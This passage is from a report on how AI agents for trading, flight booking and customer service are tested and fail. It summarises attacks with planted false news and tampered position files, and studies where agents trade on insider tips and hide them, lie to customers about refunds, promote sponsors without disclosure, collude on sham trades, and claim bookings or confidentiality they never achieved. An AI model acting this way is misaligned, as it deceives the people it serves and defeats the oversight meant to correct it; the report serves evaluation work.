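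The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average would be 4.7%, but even 100 attempts per scenario would succeed in only half of them. This variation helps a traveller whose agent happens to resist a particular attack, but it is less reassuring for the operator. An attack that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many others with the same model and settings, so the operator's losses will tend to come in clusters.

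### Customers who push or pretend

A service agent can reveal private data even when nobody plants an instruction. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports a June 2026 test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes designed 12 routine tasks, including a refund, a delivery enquiry, technical support and a flight booking. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. A language model played the user, and another instance of the same model graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety.

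The models completed between 15% and 58% of runs with no error of either kind, depending on the institute and the set of tasks. They usually recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive. They did worse when the user pressed them or when the same information was suitable for one recipient but not another.

The delivery task is the closest to an attack. A pushy customer with a delayed laptop demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In every one of Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery perfectly but failed at least one safety criterion. The third passed every safety criterion in all ten runs and was only slightly less accurate. This shows that a model can resist the pressure, and that testing the task alone would have ranked the models in the wrong order for a company that needs to protect confidential information.

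In one test run involving a refund, the customer service agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer her internal risk rating. It then included the rating in its message to her, and afterwards reported that it had kept the rating private. Anyone monitoring the agent through its own summaries would have missed the leak, so testers have to check the messages it sent.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test from Salesforce's researchers, gives some agents explicit confidentiality rules that require them to decline requests for other customers' details, internal operating data and company knowledge that isn't meant for the public. An airline can likewise run the same requests with and without a written rule to learn how much protection the rule adds.

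Such rules protect other customers only if the agent correctly identifies the person it is talking to. In the refund run, the agent accepted the customer's identity because her email and billing address matched the records. An impostor who had found both could have passed the same check without manipulating the model. An airline can avoid this weakness by making customers log in before the agent opens a booking. This also prevents a persuasive story from changing the result of the check.

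### Scoring skill and safety separately

An agent that fails its task can look safe because it never reaches the dangerous step. Suppose two agents each receive 100 refund requests. The capable one opens the customer's record every time and leaks information in 10 cases. The weak one breaks down in 80 cases before it opens the record, and leaks information in 6 of the other 20. The weak agent has fewer leaks in total, but it leaks in 30% of the cases where it opens the record, compared with 10% for the capable agent. If an update stopped the breakdowns and changed nothing else, the weak agent would leak information in about 30 of every 100 requests.

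Baek and colleagues therefore left a safety criterion out of the score when the agent had not reached the relevant step, and reported how often this happened. In one set of runs, this excluded 19% of one model's safety criteria. The grading model didn't always follow this approach. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data from them, but read only the titles. The grader praised it for keeping the data safe, while a human reviewer said the run hadn't tested this.

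The flight-booking task shows why testers must also check that the agent completed the task. In one run, the agent clicked the payment button and claimed to see a confirmation that the browser never showed. It then entered both flights in a calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. In another run, it concluded that the website was only a demonstration and made up the reservation details. A real traveller could go to the airport without a ticket, even though no attacker was involved and the agent might have kept her card number safe.

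Defences can distort a safety score in the same way. In one comparison described by Help Net Security, PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it considers suspicious, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of its tasks while under attack. The model trained with PIPETTE completed 65% of tasks when not under attack, up from 62% before training. A booking agent that stops whenever a page looks odd is safe from hijacking, but its users will soon switch the defence off.

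The two institutes' scores also differed on identical tasks. On the six tasks Singapore designed, the safest model completed 58% of runs without error in Singapore's version and 35% in Korea's. An assessor with only one set of results should allow for a difference of that size.

### False news for trading agents

A trading agent is supposed to act on news, so an attacker can manipulate it with false news without overriding its instructions. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this with a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini. For each of 15 US shares, the agent received prices, technical indicators and news, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They then added one invented news item and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. When they repeated the decisions 150 times without the invented item, neither changed, so random variation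 can't explain the results.

False information changed 62% of decisions, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two short invented reports, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who resigned over false accounts, worked on all 15 shares in every run. In a small test on one share, the arrest report stopped working when the researchers removed its named source or its urgent tone.

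The low figure for planted instructions shouldn't reassure a broker. The agent tested had no tools, so planted instructions could do little except change the trade. An agent connected to Robinhood can place orders itself and read the customer's other accounts, so they could do much more harm there.

The agent also had no way to check whether a story was true. Real news of an arrest should change a trader's decision, and a person who saw only the same text might have sold too. The 62% rate therefore applies to agents that act on their news feed without checking it. An agent that can search for a second source might do better, but Wang and Saxena didn't test one. They also didn't run a control with a harmless block of text added, so part of the effect may come from the extra text itself.

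More capable models were only partly better at resisting the attacks. Five of the strongest attacks changed GPT-4o-mini's decision in 65% of cases, GPT-4o's in 44% and GPT-5's in 45%. The arrest report had no effect on GPT-5's decision when it was not going to buy the share anyway, but it did change GPT-5's decision on other shares. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false item was labelled as adversarial, so it would have passed a test that used only labelled attacks. When the item appeared as an ordinary headline, the model changed its decision in 46% of cases.

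The most effective defence was a chain of five agents. Three analysts looked at the company's finances, its price chart and the mood of the news, a fourth combined their views, and a fifth made the trade. This reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. When three analysts debated instead, the rate was 74%, apparently because the discussion led them to agree on the false story. Adding up to 240 other headlines didn't help either, although none of them contradicted the false one. Filtering on the text alone is harder, because a false report and a true one can be identical.

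Someone with access to the agent's own files can also tamper with its records. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested adding invented trades to the files in which agents keep their positions and, separately, falsifying the reports agents receive after each order. An agent wrongly informed that its shares were sold may buy them again. This attack requires far more access than a social media post, but it is easier to catch because a program can check the agent's records against the broker's before each order. A false post about an executive's arrest is harder to check because there is no equally reliable record of such arrests.

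### What a successful attack costs

Wang and Saxena estimated the cost of false news by running their agent on two months of past prices for six shares, with $10,000 of an investor's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false story had little effect on the final balance. Daily stories that encouraged buying raised the balance by $1,309 on average, mostly because one share happened to rise, while stories that encouraged selling lowered it by $309. The main harm was that the investor lost control over his risk, because each story that encouraged buying made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 to a trade the attacker had chosen.

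The calculation assumes that these orders don't affect the price. If 1,000 identical agents read the same story, they will probably react alike and place about $16 million of orders within a short time. This could sharply raise the price of a small company's shares, and an attacker who had bought beforehand could sell to the agents. Each investor's loss is limited to the money their agent can use, but other investors who buy at the inflated price also lose.

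A hijacked booking agent usually puts less money at risk. A false recommendation might lead a traveller to overpay by $80, and an unwanted non-refundable ticket might cost her $420. Stolen card details could cost more, unless the payment credential works only for one approved purchase. An agent that stores passport details creates a further risk that a spending limit can't prevent, because those details are harder to replace than a card.

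False refunds by a customer service agent cost the company money, while leaked data harms its customers. A single $200 refund is a small loss, but other people may reuse a false story that worked. If 500 people do so before anyone notices, the company loses $100,000. It can limit this loss by capping the agent's total refunds per day as well as each refund. These caps don't protect a passenger whose travel plans the agent has revealed to a stranger, and the company can't undo that disclosure.

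## Experiments on loyalty and honesty

An agent can fail its principal or cheat a customer even when nobody is attacking it. To test for this, researchers give the agent a reason to misbehave and count how often it does. For example, the agent might receive a tip it isn't allowed to trade on, work for an operator paid by a sponsor, or handle a refund its company would rather not pay.

### A trading agent with an inside tip

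Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known experiment in 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play the investment manager of an invented firm under pressure to perform. An insider told it about a merger that wasn't public yet. Trading on such a tip is insider trading, which is illegal. GPT-4 made the trade and then left the tip out of its report to its manager, although nobody had instructed it to lie. According to Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the probability of the trade changed substantially depending on whether the instructions permitted such behaviour or strongly discouraged it.

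GPT-4 is long outdated, but researchers still use the scenario. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated it with seven models that anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They used four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure, including a threat to the organisation's survival and a high or low risk of getting caught. They ran every combination 100 times, with a single agent and with a team of three.

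| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Still hid it when the manager asked, among runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all of this, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Once an agent had made the trade, it nearly always lied about it. An investor who asks their agent to explain a suspicious order may therefore learn little, and would do better to look at what the agent read before placing the order.

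The team traded on the tip almost twice as often as the single agent. In the team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third decided. The first agent's job included passing on relevant private information, so the tip reached the third as part of another agent's advice. This may have made it seem more acceptable. The difference was largest when the agents had ethical instructions but the organisation's survival was at stake. Under those conditions, teams kept up the deception in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents.

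This complicates the case for splitting a trading agent into several. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, a chain of five agents was much harder to fool with false news than a single agent. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But a broker that adds agents to protect against false news should also test the whole team for the fault seen in the other experiment.

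Training can reduce sustained deception. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none about insider trading, the rate fell from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. In a second stage, each model wrote its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of a small model already trained for honesty. This lowered the rates to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams.

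Private investors rarely hear about mergers in advance, and Robinhood's app uses none of the seven models. But if an outside assistant connected to Robinhood can also read a customer's work e-mail, it may come across confidential news about the customer's employer and trade on it, perhaps without the customer ever noticing.

### Whether the model means to deceive

Shkolnikov objects that a misleading result doesn't prove that a model was trying to mislead. He imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit having done so. In a quarter of runs, the machine makes the trade and then denies it, though nothing in the machine depends on what anyone believes.

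To test whether the models' answers reflected more than chance, he told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B that they had traded on a tip, then asked whether they had received non-public information. He measured how strongly they favoured each answer before the program picked one at random. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about it than when the manager did. The models therefore responded to whether a lie could work. However, the effect depended heavily on the phrasing of the question. For positively phrased questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but for negatively phrased ones it was only 8 points and 1 point.

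He also compared giving the models a motive to conceal the tip with telling them outright to leave it out of the report. The explicit instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that such experiments don't show that the model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the goal could have come from the prompt or the training data. A safety assessment doesn't have to settle where the goal came from, because an investor is misled either way. The effect of the explicit instruction is a reason to examine the operator's instructions, which are much easier to change than the model.

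### Newer models under pressure

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 professional tasks, each in two versions. The neutral version contained only routine requirements, while the other added pressure, a reward, a gap in supervision or a conflict between goals. In one example of deception, the agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist. A trading agent would do the equivalent if it reported that an order had gone through after the broker rejected it.

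The results for long tasks, in which agents had to keep an accurate record as facts changed, show why a neutral test isn't enough:

| Model | Deceptive runs, neutral version | Deceptive runs, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

In the neutral version, Grok 4.5 looks almost as honest as GPT-5.6 Sol and far more honest than Opus 5. With an inducement, it is the least honest of the three. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, judged the runs. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100, and most disagreements were about information an agent had left out, which the model judged more strictly than the reviewers did. Some of the deception in these figures may therefore be omissions that a human reviewer would have accepted.

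### Booking assistants with sponsors

A booking service may earn a commission when a traveller chooses a particular airline. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how this affects an agent's advice. The operator asked the agent to favour a few randomly chosen sponsors but didn't insist on it. When a traveller asked for a flight, the agent could choose between two with comparable schedules, one from a sponsor at $1,200–1,500 and one from another airline at $500–700. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

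In a second experiment, the traveller asked to book a specific flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsor's flight anyway and often didn't disclose the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up a sponsor's flight unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
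| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Grok pushed the sponsor's flight most often but was the most open about the sponsorship, while Claude did the reverse. A tester who measured only promotion or only disclosure could therefore pick the wrong model. Fact-checking the answers wouldn't reveal either problem, because Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any of them.

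The traveller loses much more than the operator gains. At a 20% commission, the highest in the study, the operator earns $270 on a $1,350 ticket, while the traveller pays $750 more than for a $600 ticket.

To find out what drives the recommendations, the researchers fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ)

Here cₙ and cₛ are the prices of the ordinary and the sponsored flight, w is the traveller's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's basic inclination to recommend the sponsor, while β and γ are the weights it gives to the traveller's extra cost and the operator's commission. Most models responded to the traveller's cost, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. A vague request to favour sponsors was often enough to make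 models recommend them at high rates, which left little room for a bigger commission to raise those rates.

Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to travellers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A tester who uses only one kind of customer would miss this difference.

Telling the agent to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in many models. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, it usually raised the rate of these recommendations, often to above 90%. An operator therefore has to test whether such an instruction works on its chosen model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only prompts to promote the sponsors, and that real companies also have to consider whether dissatisfied travellers will come back. However, travellers who never see the cheaper flight won't know they have a reason to complain.

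*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten newer open models and two of the original ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the traveller first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1%, and for the two original models it fell from 53% to zero. Few travellers will think to ask, but a booking service could make its agent show such a table every time. The table would protect travellers less in practice than in the test, because the test had only two flights, while a real agent also chooses which flights to include.

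These tests count recommendations, which a traveller can still refuse. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues studied people choosing an e-book with either a shopping assistant or an ordinary search page. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the 2,012 participants chose randomly sponsored books substantially more often when an assistant promoted them in conversation than when a search page placed them prominently. However, when participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, the two groups didn't differ significantly. There was therefore no clear sign that persuasion had left people with books they valued less, though an unnecessary $750 on a flight would be harder to overlook.

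### Labels and list positions

An agent can also choose badly when its operator has no sponsors, because it has biases of its own. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes experiments that varied how products appear to shopping agents. A product's position on the page strongly affected the agents' choices, and the effect differed from model to model. An "Overall Pick" label from the platform greatly increased the chance that an agent chose a product, while a "Sponsored" label reduced it. The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, but how strongly varied widely.

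The aversion to sponsored products seems to conflict with the flight experiments. The results probably differ because the sponsorship came from different parties. In the flight experiments, the operator asked the agent to favour certain airlines, and developers train models to follow their operator's instructions. In the shopping experiments, the label was only information about the product. A booking agent could therefore avoid flights advertised on a travel website and still promote its own operator's sponsor.

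A tester can detect position bias by showing an agent the same flights in a different order each time. If the agent picks the first of four equally good flights in 60% of runs, rather than the 25% expected by chance, then whoever orders the list can influence which flight it buys. Testers need to repeat the test after every model update, because an agent's preferences can change between versions.

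### Refunds that customers are owed

With a service agent, loyalty and honesty can conflict, because its principal may save money if the customer doesn't get what she is owed. Such dishonesty is hard to test for, since an agent that wrongly denies a refund may have misread the policy. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that addresses this problem by first asking the agent a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to the refund. The agent's later conversation with the customer counts only if it answered that question correctly.

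The test has 112 cases in eight fields, including airline refunds, shop refunds and billing disputes. In 64 of them, the customer is entitled to what she asks for. In one version, the agent's instructions include a business reason to prefer the outcome that suits the company, but no order to lie. In another, they include an order to deny the claim and invent an explanation. The table gives the share of conversations in which the agent lied, and the ranges cover customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

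| Model | Business incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The average over all 18 models was about 25% with the incentive and 69% with the instruction. An airline can get an honest agent by choosing the right model, but a dishonest company can get most models to lie for it. Customers therefore can't infer that an agent is honest from which model it uses, unless that model also refuses direct instructions to lie.

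In every field except debt collection, at least 82% of the lies involved an invented policy, such as a rule against refunds for opened packages, which is hard for a customer to challenge. In KnownLieBench, the simulated customer can look up the real policy and her own record, and does so more often if she distrusts the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, a lie succeeded 18% of the time with a distrustful customer and 58% of the time with a trusting one. Because the customer was simulated, these rates don't predict how often real people would be fooled. But a real passenger usually can't check the airline's records, which would make some lies harder to catch than in the test.

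A service agent can also be too generous. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, found ways around an airline's no-change rule, apparently out of sympathy. An agent that granted every request would look perfectly honest in the 64 cases where a refund is due. Testers could detect this fault by also counting how much money the agent gives away in the other 48 cases, where it should refuse.

### When agents deal with each other

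A traveller's booking agent may soon negotiate mostly with airlines' agents. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, to study such encounters. Customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and pay. Researchers can measure how much customers gain and how easily the agents can be manipulated. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) noted that few studies had systematically examined how consumers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents, or how the agents' abilities affect the outcome.

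Later experiments give mixed results on whether the side with the stronger model wins. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent link between a model's size and its success at bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates companies buying from suppliers, reports that the class of model significantly affects whether the agents agree, how long they take and how much of the possible gain they obtain.

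These results are compatible because they measure different things. If an airline would accept as little as $100 to change a flight and the traveller would pay up to $200, any price in between gives them a combined gain of $100. The price determines how they split it, so at $110 the traveller gains $90 and the airline $10. Better models may help both sides reach a deal without helping either side get a better price.

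Slow bargaining can also use up much of the gain. When the seller made the first offer in the supply experiment, the agents reached a deal in 99.4% of cases but needed about three rounds, twice as many as ideally rational negotiators. After losses from delay, the agents kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 93% for the ideal negotiators. For a traveller, a delay could mean missing the last cheap seat.

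In the MERIT experiments, market power had a clearer effect than model size, and every buyer's agent did worse against a monopolist. A passenger who already holds a ticket is in a similar position to a buyer facing a monopolist, so a better booking agent may save her money when she chooses a flight but can't do much for her afterwards.

Two agents can also cheat together. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated its results. For example, if a company sells $10,000 of coffee to a partner and buys it back at the same price, both report $10,000 of sales although no customer has bought any coffee. The trades went ahead only if the other agent agreed, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. A test that pairs an agent with only one kind of counterparty could therefore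 miss the fault. The risk may be greater if a booking company and an airline use the same model, because an agent that proposes a dishonest deal may be more likely to accept one.

### From the laboratory to real customers

In all of these simulations, the agent's choices have no real consequences. Onyame and colleagues decided in advance everything the agents would see, which made the runs comparable but, as they acknowledge, left out the complexity of real use. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where an agent runs a vending machine business, GPT-4o writes the suppliers' e-mails, so no real supplier loses anything if the agent cheats.

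A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Apollo's scenario has been public since 2023, and Shkolnikov reused its invented names, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. A model that recognises the scenario might behave better than it would in use, making the published rates too low, or it might play the crooked trader that the story seems to call for, making them too high. A company can reduce this problem by building tests from its own past conversations and changing only one detail, such as adding a sponsor or making a refund more expensive.

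The wording of a test can also have a large effect, as Shkolnikov's questions showed. Wu and colleagues checked this by rewording the sponsorship instruction twice, and the average rate of sponsored recommendations didn't change significantly. That is reassuring about the overall result, but an average over many models can hide changes in individual models, and an operator usually deploys only one.

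Even with identical wording, a technical error can reverse the conclusion. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight test, they set the output limit for the judging models too low. Some judges used it all on reasoning and returned no verdict, which the program counted as unclear. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. In another version, the judge could read the agent's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and took this to mean that the agent had told the traveller about them. The measured rate of concealment was therefore 3% instead of about 96%. Both errors made the agents look loyal, and an operator hoping for that result might not have looked further. Reading a few dozen of the conversations alongside the judge's verdicts would probably have exposed them.

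## Observation of agents in use

Records of everyday use avoid many of the doubts about experiments because customers have real money and real trips at stake. But companies hold most of these records and choose which figures to publish, so outsiders know roughly how many people use each kind of agent and very little about how often the agents go wrong.

### Agent accounts and trading volume

Robinhood's customers opened more than 70,000 agent accounts between late May and early July 2026, according to The Information. Press reports around 1 October put the total at over 150,000. Customers opened roughly 12,000 accounts a week at first and 6,500 a week after early July, which suggests the initial rush had slowed before Robinhood added agents to its own app. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September, or about one agent account for every 190 customers.

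The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much the agents trade. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers appeared to use their agent accounts mainly for research. Others, he said, were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting several agents against each other.

Trading volume matters more for the market, but the only figure for it is a forecast. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, Neil McDonald, the US chief executive of the broker Moomoo, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of Moomoo's volume by the end of 2026. Moomoo has offered agent trading since April and has an interest in making it look popular. Still, the forecast could come true with few users. If 2% of customers had agents and each agent traded 12 times as much as an ordinary customer, agents would account for about 20% of the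 volume.

### Customers' results

The same article describes several satisfied users. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, said he had turned $3,000 into $8,000 within a few months with an agent that trades options.

Luck alone could produce many such stories. Suppose 1,000 people start with $3,000 each, and their agents make bets that are fair on average until the account reaches $8,000 or is empty. Fair bets don't change the average balance, so about 375 people will end up with $8,000 and 625 with nothing (375 × $8,000 = 1,000 × $3,000). The 375 winners can all truthfully say that they more than doubled their money, although their agents have no skill. They are more likely than the losers to post about it or talk to a journalist.

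Some of the stories are false. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a post claiming a return of 5,860% in two days on the prediction market Polymarket. The post had 4.7 million views before another account showed that the claim was impossible.

The article's main example is Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a trading agent on Claude. Trading with simulated money, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies, but it was down by as much as 22% along the way. When Nesler gave it about $30 to use on another prediction market, it won around 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost everything. An agent with that win rate would still lose 20 cents per bet on average if it gained $1 on each win and lost $2 on each loss.

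Users may also judge an agent against a low standard. Colin Edsman, another investor in the Wall Street Journal article, said his agents were beating most of the accounts he ran himself. But most people who trade individual shares lose money or underperform, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026), so an agent can trade better than its owner and still do worse than a cheap index fund.

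Better data exist for an AI adviser that recommends portfolios and leaves the purchase to the investor. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman, who obtained the records of a registered US adviser that uses ChatGPT models. The records cover 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024 and 4,535 recommended portfolios. Investors bought about 10% of these portfolios.

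Portfolios did worse when investors intervened more. Over two quarters, each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and mentioning a particular share with a 9.5% lower one. The lower ratios came from higher risk rather than lower returns. Investors who like risk may write more messages, which would produce the same pattern even if the messages did no harm. However, the last portfolio in a long conversation also did worse than the first, and both belong to the same investor.

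Investors then tended to buy the riskier portfolios and ignore the safer ones. An approval step for a trading agent can stop orders the investor doesn't want, but many investors seem to want orders that are bad for them. The odds of a purchase were 43% higher when the adviser's language was positive rather than neutral, so an agent's tone can influence the person who is supposed to check its orders.

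Nesler had a similar effect on his own agent, repeatedly pushing it towards riskier trades when it kept choosing large, established companies. A portfolio of a few famous companies can look cautious compared with options trading and still be risky compared with an index fund. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, quoted by Hindustan Times, found that AI models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies with a lot of media coverage, and found no sign that these portfolios did better than passive benchmarks. If many agents prefer the same famous companies, their orders will also be correlated.

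None of this gives the average return of customers who let an agent trade for them. A broker could calculate that average, provided it included closed accounts. In the example of the 1,000 investors, a broker that left out the 625 empty accounts would report an average gain of 167%.

### Interest in booking agents and actual use

AI agents are not yet widely used in travel. In a McKinsey survey quoted by The Business Times, 90% of travel executives said their organisations used generative AI in some form, but only 2% said agentic AI was widely deployed. PYMNTS reports that 70% of consumers are interested in using agentic AI to plan travel, but traffic from language models accounts for less than 1% of room nights at Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com.

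The second figure is a rough guide to how many bookings agents make. It probably includes people who ask a chatbot for a hotel, follow a link and book the room themselves, and it may leave out agents that look like ordinary visitors. It concerns hotel rooms, so the share for flights could be different.

Many commercial assistants leave the riskiest steps of booking to the traveller. When the Business Times reporter tested Ixigo's assistant, Tara, it told him to select the flight, enter his details, choose the seats and pay by himself. General assistants such as ChatGPT often plan a trip and then send the traveller to another website to buy it. This protects travellers from unwanted purchases, but it also means that agents have made few real purchases that could show how often they buy the wrong ticket.

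Ixigo is testing complete bookings internally and says it won't release them until it is "100 per cent sure" of their precision. No number of tests can provide complete certainty. An agent that gets one booking in 1,000 wrong has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without an error. Ixigo would therefore need about 3,000 flawless test bookings to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Even then, a million bookings a year could include several hundred wrong ones.

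### Field studies of customer service

Customer service has the best field studies, but the best known is about software that helps employees. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI tool gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those still waiting for it. The tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, change or ignore.

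Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained the most. The most skilled and experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The study measured the software and the workers' judgement together, so its results don't show what would happen if the company, or an airline, replaced its workers with the software. If, for example, 5% of the software's suggestions are wrong and workers catch four out of five of those, 1% of the replies customers receive are wrong. If the software replied directly, it would be faster and cheaper, but 5% of the replies would be wrong.

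Field experiments have also tested software that deals with customers alone. Luo, Tong and colleagues, in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a sales call from a person or a voice bot. When customers weren't told the caller was a bot, it sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Fang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), ran a series of experiments at an online retailer and found that a chatbot answering shoppers' questions before they bought anything raised sales by about 16%.

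Both experiments used random assignment, so the bots are unlikely to have received easier customers. But the experiments measured sales, which an agent can increase with false promises as well as correct answers. A similar experiment for a safety assessment would have to count wrong answers, unjustified refusals and lost bookings. Luo and colleagues' result also suggests that a company can lose money by disclosing that it uses AI, so an assessor shouldn't assume that companies will disclose this.

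### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published the most widely quoted figures on automated service. In February 2024 it said its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. It also said that customers resolved their issues in less than two minutes, down from 11, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff.

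These are a company's own figures about a product it was promoting, and they don't come from an experiment. If the assistant handles simple questions and passes difficult ones to employees, its conversations will be shorter and its customers more satisfied even if it is no better than a person at answering any given question. The fall in repeat enquiries is more informative because it is some evidence of whether the answers worked, but other changes at Klarna could have contributed to it.

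In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 employees later that year. The episode is therefore poor evidence that automated service fails, but it shows that a company can publish excellent averages and still conclude a year later that its service has suffered.

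### What counts as resolved

Suppliers of service agents usually advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent resolves without a human. Intercom counts a conversation with Fin, its well-known service agent, as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It charges its clients for each resolution.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact an airline's agent. 400 confirm that it helped, 270 leave without saying whether it did, and 330 ask for a person. Intercom's definition counts the first two groups as resolved, so the resolution rate is 67%. If half of the customers who left silently had given up, the agent helped only 53.5% of customers. The airline can't tell from the chat which of them gave up, and when a passenger gives up on a $135 refund, the unpaid refund looks like a saving in the airline's accounts.

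A count of resolved cases without a total is even less informative. According to Ixigo's annual report, its voice bot resolved more than 150,000 calls "end to end" in late 2025, when the Indian airline IndiGo cancelled many flights. The bot clearly handled a lot of calls at a time when human staff would have struggled to keep up. But the number isn't enough to tell how many other callers hung up or what happened to their trips. A company can measure resolution more accurately by checking whether customers get in touch again within a week, through any channel, and whether the refund or rebooking they asked for was actually made.

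Surveys reach some of the people whom company records miss. Gartner, a research company, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their main worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. These answers measure attitudes, and many respondents may have been thinking of older chatbots. Qualtrics, which sells survey software, asked more than 20,000 consumers about their experience in 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said it had brought them no benefit, almost four times the rate for other uses of AI. Reported experience is more relevant to safety than attitudes are, but customers who hadn't yet discovered that a confident answer was wrong may have counted it as a benefit.

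### The 2025 AI Agent Index

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose about them. They used public documents, demonstrations and corrections from the developers, and didn't test how the agents behave. Its autonomy levels come from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, and range from 1, where the user directs everything, to 5, where the user only observes.

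| Type of agent | Number | Autonomy | Safety fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | 64% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1–2 while a company designs the agent, 3–5 in use | 63% |
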